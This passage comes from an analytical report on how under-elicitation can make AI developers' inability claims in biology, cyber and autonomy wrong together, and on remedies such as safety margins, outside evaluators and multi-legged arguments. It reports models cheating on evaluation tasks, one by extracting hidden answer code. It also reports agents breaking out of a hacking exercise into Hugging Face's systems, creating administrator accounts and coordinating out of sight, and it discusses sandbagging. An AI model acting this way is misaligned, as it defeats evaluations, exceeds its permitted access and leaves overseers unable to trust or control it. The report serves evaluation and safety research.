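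| Means of elicitation | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy, including software and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Possible gain: poor prompts held back mid-2025 models, according to Rodriguez and colleagues | Gain: one added sentence raised a score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 | Not tested separately |
| Better scaffold or tools | Possible gain: o4-mini-high did better on a real robot with errors fed back | Gain: GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 with the Naptime scaffold and 20 attempts, up from 0.05 in Meta's paper (0.20 when Project Zero reran Meta's prompt with 20 attempts) | Possible gain: 4 of 10 failed runs succeeded after METR staff rewound them |
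| Repeated attempts | Not tested on laboratory work. Gain on medical conversations, if someone can pick the best answer | Gain: GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.36 to 0.76 on the program-crashing test | Gain: about 0.15 to 0.72 when Google DeepMind counted several attempts |
| More inference-time compute | Mixed: small changes in both directions on virology questions, none on medical conversations | Gain: another 8% of tasks between 10 and 50 million tokens | Gain at small budgets on software tasks, little at large ones |
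| Fine-tuning | Gain: gpt-oss, mostly from removing refusals and better browsing | No clear gain for gpt-oss. Large gain for a model with a deliberately hidden skill | Not tested on AI research for gpt-oss. Gain on programming for models with a hidden skill |
| Letting the model work without a novice | Possible gain: 0.253 to 0.492 on molecular biology questions, from Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | Does not apply: the model already works alone |

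## Has better elicitation ever overturned an inability claim?

Better scaffolds, larger token budgets and fine-tuning have all raised scores, but a higher score doesn't necessarily make an inability claim false. Suppose a developer says its model can't carry out a certain kind of attack, and would give up the claim if the model solved 60% of a set of exercises. The model solves 20% at first, and 45% with a better scaffold. That is a large elicitation gap, but the claim stands because the score is still below 60%. If the developer's next model solves 70% a year later, that result isn't new evidence about the old model. The original claim fails only if someone gets the old model to do what the developer said it couldn't.

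OpenAI didn't reverse what it had said about earlier models when it decided to treat Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic's November statement to investors about faster AI research didn't reverse its verdict on any older model either, because the company based the statement on future models and its overall pace.

A claim can also be true even after the evidence for it is discredited. If a doctor misreads an X-ray and tells a patient that her arm isn't broken, his reading gives her no reason to believe him, but her arm may still be fine.

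Five cases, one in biology and the rest in cyber and autonomy, come close to being examples of an overturned inability claim. In some of them, the evidence for the claim turned out to be weak, but later evidence did not clearly show in any of the five that the model had a dangerous capability the claim had ruled out.

### Meta's hacking test

Project Zero's retest of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of exercises from 5% to 100%. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman calls Meta's reasoning that its tests ruled out dangerous capabilities "totally wrong". But he also says the model didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities. Glazunov and Brand's warning that real security research is much harder than these exercises supports him.

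Whether better elicitation overturned Meta's inability claim depends on which statement counts as the claim. Project Zero showed within two months that the narrower one, that language models do badly at exploiting flaws in short programs, was false for GPT-4 Turbo. But on Stein-Perlman's reading, Meta's broader conclusion that models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence still held.

A useless test can look reliable for years if the models are weak, because the conclusion that they are safe is likely to be true anyway. Suppose there was a 5% chance that a model from 2024 was dangerous at hacking. A test that could never have revealed the danger (*e* = 0) leaves that chance at 5%, so a developer that calls the model safe has a 95% chance of being right. If a newer model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a developer that relies on the same test to call it safe has a 50% chance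 of being wrong.

### OpenAI's verdict on o3 in biology

In 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but placed o3 below its High threshold. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI considered one test nearly saturated, and that o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 lacked the dangerous capability.

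OpenAI began treating its leading models as High in July 2025. This does not show that it had been wrong about o3, because a newer model can cross a threshold that an older one did not reach. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too imprecise to settle the question.

An error about o3 could also have affected OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it, and compared the result mainly with o3. If o3 had really been above the High threshold, a gpt-oss score about level with o3's would have been a reason for concern.

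### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence was inadequate.

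The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. To answer, staff had to estimate an elicitation gap that nobody had measured. METR doubted that staff could do this well, especially for a model they hadn't used for long. It had found in earlier trials that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

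The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous survey would have been weak support for calling the risk very low.

Five of the 16 survey participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

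METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was more concerned that contacting only those who gave worrying answers could bias the results. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level.

METR had two objections to the argument itself. First, AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field, assuming that a model would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Without one, a mistake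 about AI research could carry over to the other fields even if each had its own tests.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the risk report alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Public use is a broad test of elicitation, since many people try their own prompts and scaffolds. But this evidence came after the release, so Anthropic could not have relied on it when deciding to release the model.

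### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

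| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

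Counting cheating as failure may underestimate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR notes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The same model might therefore have had a different time horizon in a different set-up.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its judgement on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If OpenAI's elicitation understated all its recent models by a similar amount, Sol's scores would still fit the trend, so this evidence would not reveal the error.

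OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives some more direct evidence for METR's judgement about full automation. OpenAI tested Sol on 41 bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and the model solved only some of them. However, this result also came from OpenAI's own elicitation.

### Did the Hugging Face attack contradict OpenAI's claim?

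In the same system card, OpenAI reported that in testing Sol could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", and therefore placed it below Critical in cybersecurity. Two days later, agents running Sol and another OpenAI model began breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

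To rule this out, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used software, including browsers, with a large compute budget. Sol worked for days and found promising flaws, but never built a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into control of the program. Irregular had already shown in separate tests that Sol could find serious unknown flaws in some products, although it solved only 19 of 197 challenges.

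OpenAI attributed most of the July attack to the other model, which it used only for internal research. That model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its agents developed the main chain of exploits and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board.

Sol's confirmed part was smaller. One Sol agent created a repository using login details that someone had left exposed online. Another reproduced an exploit that the internal model's agents had already used, and ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. It obtained temporary credentials but failed to get broader access. Two others copied or read small amounts of private data.

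These actions don't show that Sol could have carried out the whole attack alone, so they don't clearly contradict OpenAI's claim. The case against the claim would be stronger if Sol's agents had developed the main exploits. OpenAI described the attack as a success against "hardened production environments", so it would be hard to argue that the target was too easy to count.

The internal model came much closer to meeting the second definition of Critical, because its agents devised a new attack while trying to solve test exercises. But OpenAI was running those exercises to measure what the model could do, so the attack did not overturn a finished inability claim about that model.

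OpenAI promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI still treated an updated version of Sol as High.

The attack does show that testing a model alone can miss a lot. If the Sol agent learned the exploit from the message board, as other agents did, then another model had solved the problem that Sol had struggled with in testing. Someone who buys access to Sol won't get notes from an unreleased OpenAI model, but might have help from a human expert or a published exploit. OpenAI's tests of Sol alone are weak evidence of what it could do with that help.

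The set-up also affected how often agents misbehaved. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more tokens for reasoning. In preliminary experiments, using OpenAI's production software and system prompt made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the exercise. Testers who used only the production set-up might never have seen the behaviour.

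The attack is also relevant to an autonomy claim. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could keep running without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents could plausibly start small deployments like this but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

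The July agents operated for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing, but this doesn't contradict METR's finding. OpenAI was still training the internal model in May or later, after METR's assessment period. Once OpenAI investigated, it was also able to remove the agents' access, including the 22 administrator accounts they had created.

### Why a false claim might go unnoticed

A developer that has released a better model has little reason to keep improving the scaffold for the old one. Outside testers don't make up for this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR says it only "occasionally" tests released models without the developer's involvement.

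The people best placed to contradict a developer may also need its permission to publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on Sol, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review of Opus 4.6. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions and Anthropic made no redactions. METR did not need the four companies' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report*, but any of them could have left the project silently. Outside review is also optional in some cases. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that can request an outside review of Anthropic's August risk report had not done so.

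Vague thresholds make it hard to tell what would count as a reversal. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman points out that Google gave scores from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance or saying what result would change its conclusion. A higher score wouldn't clearly refute the claim.

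A developer can also replace a faulty test without revisiting the claims that relied on it. OpenAI dropped OPQA, a test of AI research ability, after finding that some of its problems couldn't be solved under the test conditions. Earlier models' failures on those problems were not evidence of inability, but finding the fault didn't show that those models were dangerous.

Real harm might expose a false inability claim, but only if someone notices the harm and identifies the model. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a hacking evaluation. Staff traced it to the evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the later attack, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. A criminal who discovered a new ability in a public model would have good reason to hide it, and an ability that nobody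 tries to use leaves no evidence.

For these reasons, a lack of clear reversals is only weak evidence that inability claims are reliable. Suppose developers make 20 independent claims, and each has a 10% chance of being false. If every false claim were discovered, there would be only a 12% chance of seeing no reversals. If only a quarter were discovered, that chance would be 60%. If the claims shared an elicitation error, the false ones would tend to occur together, which would make seeing no reversals even more likely at the same 10% failure rate.

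## Which remedies for under-elicitation still work when the error is shared?

A false inability claim can go unnoticed for a long time, so developers need precautions that work before anyone discovers the error. Most of the usual precautions help when a single test goes wrong, but some help much less when one mistake lowers the biological, cyber and autonomy results together.

### Safety margins

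A safety margin can protect a claim even if nobody knows whether a weak scaffold, a missing tool or a low token limit caused the shortfall.

A margin that covers only domain-specific gains leaves all three claims exposed to a shared error. In the earlier example, better elicitation added the same 0, 10 or 20 points in every domain, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each domain had a 50% chance of gaining another 10. If all three claims have margins of 10 points, they fail together about 14% of the time. Margins of 20 points reduce this to about 1%, and margins of 30 points reduce it to zero.

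That zero depends on the assumption that the shared gain never exceeds 20 points. If the gain were 40 points, all three claims would fail despite their 30-point margins. A developer might measure the elicitation gap only once, probably in cyber, where a computer can grade the exercises, and use the result to set every margin. If that estimate is too low, all three will be too narrow.

AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a margin based on estimates from older models may also be too narrow for newer ones.

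A margin is also unreliable against sandbagging, because a model that can hide its ability might score 5 as easily as 40. Wide margins will also sometimes lead a developer to restrict a model that is in fact harmless. This may matter little to a company that already has good safeguards. OpenAI gave up its cyber claim for Astra on doubt alone, and announced this the day after reaching that conclusion.

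### Outside evaluators

Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous capability, and so does an outside evaluator. If their errors are independent, there is a 25% chance that both miss it. If the evaluator uses the developer's scaffold, token limit and snapshot, that chance could be close to 50%, in which case the second test would add very little.

Barrett and colleagues used a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini given roles such as economist and policy analyst, to estimate how likely various objections to a cyber safety case were to hold. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they counted as a benefit. They had also tested the method on 100 forecasting questions and found it better calibrated on them than the forecasting website Metaculus. But consistency among copies of one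 model can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The panel put the chance that models would scheme and get around fine-tuning at 19%. If GPT-4o-mini underestimates that danger, 50 more copies probably would too.

Human evaluators at different organizations can also share a method. Google tested Gemini 2.5 on five of METR's AI research tasks using METR's scaffold. If METR had repeated those tests with the same scaffold, it could have caught a grading mistake but not a weakness in the scaffold.

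Evaluators can easily change a scaffold or token limit, but changing their access to the model is harder. Only the developer can supply a helpful-only version of a model whose weights it keeps secret, so every outside evaluator may start from the same flawed snapshot. An evaluator could partly address this by also testing the final snapshot, or by fine-tuning it separately if the developer allows.

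Specialisation makes a shared error harder for evaluators to spot. SecureBio mainly tests biology, Irregular tests hacking ability, and METR mostly studies autonomy. Each could find its own results plausible without knowing that the other two had used the same model snapshot. The UK AI Security Institute works in several fields, so it is better placed to compare how a developer prepared the model for each.

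Barrett and colleagues also recommend reviewers whose job is to find faults. They compare a safety case to a trial, with the developer as the defence and the reviewers as the prosecution. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. METR's review of Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 shows that reviewers can find an argument inadequate even when they accept its conclusion. However, a reviewer who only reads about the tests can't discover how the model would have performed with a better scaffold.

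### Retesting after release

Repeating a test with the same scaffold will usually reproduce the same error. Retesting helps when the testers use something new, such as a scaffold built after the release.

A retest in one domain can also suggest that scores in the others are too low. If a new general-purpose scaffold greatly raises a model's hacking score, the developer should try it on biology and AI research before relying on older results in those domains. Cyber is a practical place to start because agents can finish a set of exercises in hours or days, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks.

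Retesting finds the error only after people have had access to the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can then add safeguards or withdraw the model, but published weights can't be taken back. If the tests of an open-weight model share an error, its release could give users several dangerous capabilities at once, so the serious attempt at elicitation has to come before release. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss was such an attempt, though it didn't cover AI research.

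### Two lines of evidence for one claim

A developer can support an inability claim with two kinds of evidence, so that a flaw in one may leave the other intact. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much confidence the second leg adds in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*.

Their example is a software-controlled safety system. The claim is that it fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. One leg is testing, in which the system handles 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. The other is a formal check that the software meets its specification, the description of what it should do.

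The test results mean little unless the oracle, which decides whether the system responded properly, is correct. The formal check also depends on a correct specification. These assumptions are linked, because someone who misunderstands what the system should do may put the same mistake into both the oracle and the specification.

Suppose an expert thinks each of two assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, and that there is a 10% chance both are false. If the assumptions were independent, that last figure would be 4%. In Littlewood and Wright's model, the formal check alone then leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and testing alone leaves 7.4%. Multiplying these figures gives 0.9% doubt when both are used, but the correct figure is 6.2%, so adding the formal check removes only about a sixth of the doubt that testing left.

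A second leg can reduce doubt more than that. Under another set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves about 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but still above the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

Good results can even make an expert less confident. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence in the system from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a perfect record could come from either a safe system or a faulty oracle that never detects failures. Littlewood and Wright found such cases by numerical search and don't claim that real experts hold beliefs like these.

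Inability tests can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose models like the one under test usually solve one in five easy hacking exercises, and the tester thinks there is a 5% chance that the scaffold is broken. The model then fails 20 of these exercises in a row. This would happen about 1.2% of the time with a working scaffold and every time with a broken one, so the probability that the scaffold is broken rises from 5% to 82%. A tester who looked only at the score would take the 20 failures as strong evidence of inability.

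Testers can catch a shared set-up error by including harmless tasks that the model should pass, run with the same scaffold and model snapshot as the dangerous ones. If the model fails them, the set-up is faulty, probably in every domain that uses it. This check would miss a model that sandbags only on dangerous tasks, since it would still pass the harmless ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show that the confidence gained by combining lines of evidence depends on how much they overlap. Two lines of evidence that each justify 49% confidence in a claim together justify 74% if they are independent, but still only 49% if they remove exactly the same doubts.

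In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the program gives 90%. If the two are independent, together they give 99.5%. They then suppose that an assessor is only 90% confident that the two are independent and different enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, less than testing alone gives. This seems too pessimistic, because the tests still justify 95% even if the analysis adds nothing. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives about 99%. Even so, a 10% chance of complete overlap nearly doubles the remaining doubt, from 0.5% to 0.95%.

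Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend general use of the two simpler methods that Barrett's team used, multiplying confidences and adding doubts. Both methods treat every supporting claim as necessary, so they can't raise confidence when two lines of evidence support each other.

Two kinds of evidence for an inability claim may be less independent than they look. For example, the red teaming and automated biology tests of Mythos 5.1 both relied heavily on one helpful-only snapshot. An independent second line of evidence is easier to build for the autonomy claim, because a developer can measure the pace of its own research, but nobody can collect similar evidence from everyday work on biological weapons.

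### Remedies that fail for the same reasons

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) studied the related problem of how much protection a developer gains by combining several alignment techniques. These techniques aim to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developer's goals. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate between two AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations were a better pair. By Dung and Mai's ratings, both clearly fail under only one of the seven conditions, when the model generalises from its training in dangerous ways. They argue that researchers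 should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons to a more reliable one that fails for the same reasons as the rest.

They call the analysis exploratory and explicitly exclude safety evaluations from it, so their ratings don't apply to elicitation, but their method of comparing techniques does. The table rates four remedies for under-elicitation against three possible shared errors. These ratings are judgements based on the experiments in earlier sections.

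| Remedy | Weak scaffold or low token limit in every domain | Helpful-only snapshot that has lost ability | Model that holds back on anything dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider safety margins | Work if they exceed the gap | Work if they exceed the gap | Unreliable, because the model can choose how badly to do |
| Outside evaluator with a different scaffold and a larger budget but the same snapshot | Good chance of finding it | Little help | Little help |
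| Testing the final snapshot too | No help | Good chance of finding it, unless refusals hide the ability | No help |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks | Limited help: gpt-oss kept making tool mistakes and giving up early | May restore some of the ability | Best chance: it worked on two models with planted sandbagging |

No remedy works well against all three errors. Hiring a second outside evaluator with access to the same snapshot would improve the first column but barely change the others. The developer would probably learn more by spending the money on fine-tuning, even though it is a poor way to fix a bad scaffold.

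### Tracing one assumption through several safety cases

The overconfidence item on Barrett and colleagues' checklist is more useful for a shared elicitation error than the compatibility question, which would miss it. In the item's example, a developer learns that methods like its own have under-elicited a capability and becomes less confident in its own results. The biology team could likewise become less confident in its results when the cyber team finds a fault in a scaffold they both use.

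Even then, the biology team still has to wait for someone to find the fault. A more direct checklist question would be, "Which assumptions appear in more than one safety case, and which claims would fail if each assumption were false?"

In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) developed a way to answer this kind of question within a single safety case. They had come across a safety case that had already been issued when someone discovered that a piece of test equipment was out of calibration, which cast doubt on every result that depended on the equipment. Safety cases are usually structured as trees, which cannot show that evidence on different branches came from the same machine.

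Hobbs and colleagues label each piece of evidence with details such as who produced it, who approved it and what equipment they used. A program then picks a label, lowers confidence in all the evidence with that label, and recalculates confidence in the main claim.

Hobbs and colleagues tried this on a safety case with 42 pieces of evidence, which they had constructed for a train control system. The program flagged that a fictional approver, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the main claim by about 68%. The researchers look at relative changes like this one because they don't trust the absolute confidence figures.

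The method still needs a trial on a real safety case. Adding the labels by hand was tedious, although a company could take most of them from its existing records. People could also evade some of the checks. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an approver could, for example, leave a report unread for two days and then sign it.

An AI developer could label each test result with the model snapshot, scaffold version, token limit, grader and any fine-tuning data used, then run the analysis across all its safety cases. For Mythos 5.1, the labels would have shown that much of the biology evidence but little of the cyber evidence came from the helpful-only snapshot, so doubts about that snapshot would have weakened the biological claim much more than the cyber claim.

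This analysis is much less useful for sandbagging. All the evidence comes from the same model, so a label for the model would link every result without showing which ones were too low. Even for scaffolds, the labels can show only which claims depend on the scaffold, and someone still has to find out how good that scaffold is.

### Company frameworks and the EU code

The EU code's rule that elicitation should match potential attackers and expected use is a sensible standard for each risk. But a developer could try to meet it separately in biology and cyber while using the same weak snapshot for both.

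According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It plans to combine cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent and more rigorous "Deep Dives". A deep dive in one domain could help check the others. If one found far more hacking ability than the Scalable Evaluations had, OpenAI would have reason to distrust its Scalable Evaluations for biology too, at least where they used the same set-up.

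OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists Research Categories, which are areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques for them. They include long-range autonomy, nuclear and radiological risks, and sandbagging. Sandbagging is an odd fit because it can hide capabilities in all the other categories. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's AI law and the EU code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

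Google and Anthropic have rules that allow for some error by letting them act early. Google's alert thresholds work something like a safety margin, and Anthropic can act on its CB-1 and AI research thresholds before it is certain that its models have crossed them.

None of these rules requires developers to consider whether one elicitation error could affect several domains. Alert thresholds, for instance, give less warning than they should if the same error has lowered every score.

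The American nuclear rule on correlated failure rates is to include the correlation or justify leaving it out. A similar rule would suit AI. It could require developers to list the snapshots, scaffolds and limits that several claims depend on, and then either estimate the effect of a shared error or explain why it would be small. The list would add little paperwork for a company that already keeps records of its tests. The estimate would be harder, because someone would have to measure how far the tests understate the model's capabilities.

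### Measuring the gap and paying for it

To measure a shared gap directly, testers would have to compare a plain set-up with a better one on the same models in all three domains. They could use the UK AI Security Institute's existing protocol for elicitation experiments. They could also read the failed runs, as METR did with GPT-4o. If a model gives up early in all three domains, that is a likely shared cause of the gap.

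Computing for such an experiment can cost little. With 50 tasks in each of three domains, two set-ups and five attempts at each task, the testers need 1,500 runs. At $10 per run, roughly what AISI paid for each cyber run with 50 million tokens, the total is $15,000. The staff time to build the better set-up and read the failures would probably cost much more.

Laboratory biology trials take far more work. Active Site's trial scheduled nearly 24,000 participant-hours in the laboratory, and its result was still very imprecise. Repeating the trial with a second set-up for every new model isn't realistic, so testers will have to measure most of the gap on computer tasks and accept that it may differ in the laboratory.

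Testers also need to know how many tokens are enough. AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets". It raises the token limit and checks whether the model can then solve harder tasks. Once a higher limit no longer helps the model solve harder tasks, a failure is less likely to be due to the limit.

This directly addresses one possible shared error, a token budget that is too low in every domain. The budget has to be specific to the kind of task, though, because a minimum measured on HealthBench's medical conversations would be far too low for hacking. If the scaffold makes the model repeat itself, its results will level off and make an insufficient budget look sufficient.

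Long tasks make this expensive. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost about $200, 20 times as much as one of AISI's 50-million-token runs. Five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost about $100,000 for one model with one scaffold.

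AISI is therefore also trying to forecast performance at high budgets from cheaper runs. These forecasts would need checking in each domain. AISI has so far found the link between human working time and tokens only in cyber and software tasks. A developer that used one formula to forecast results in biology, cyber and AI research would add another assumption that could make all three claims wrong together.
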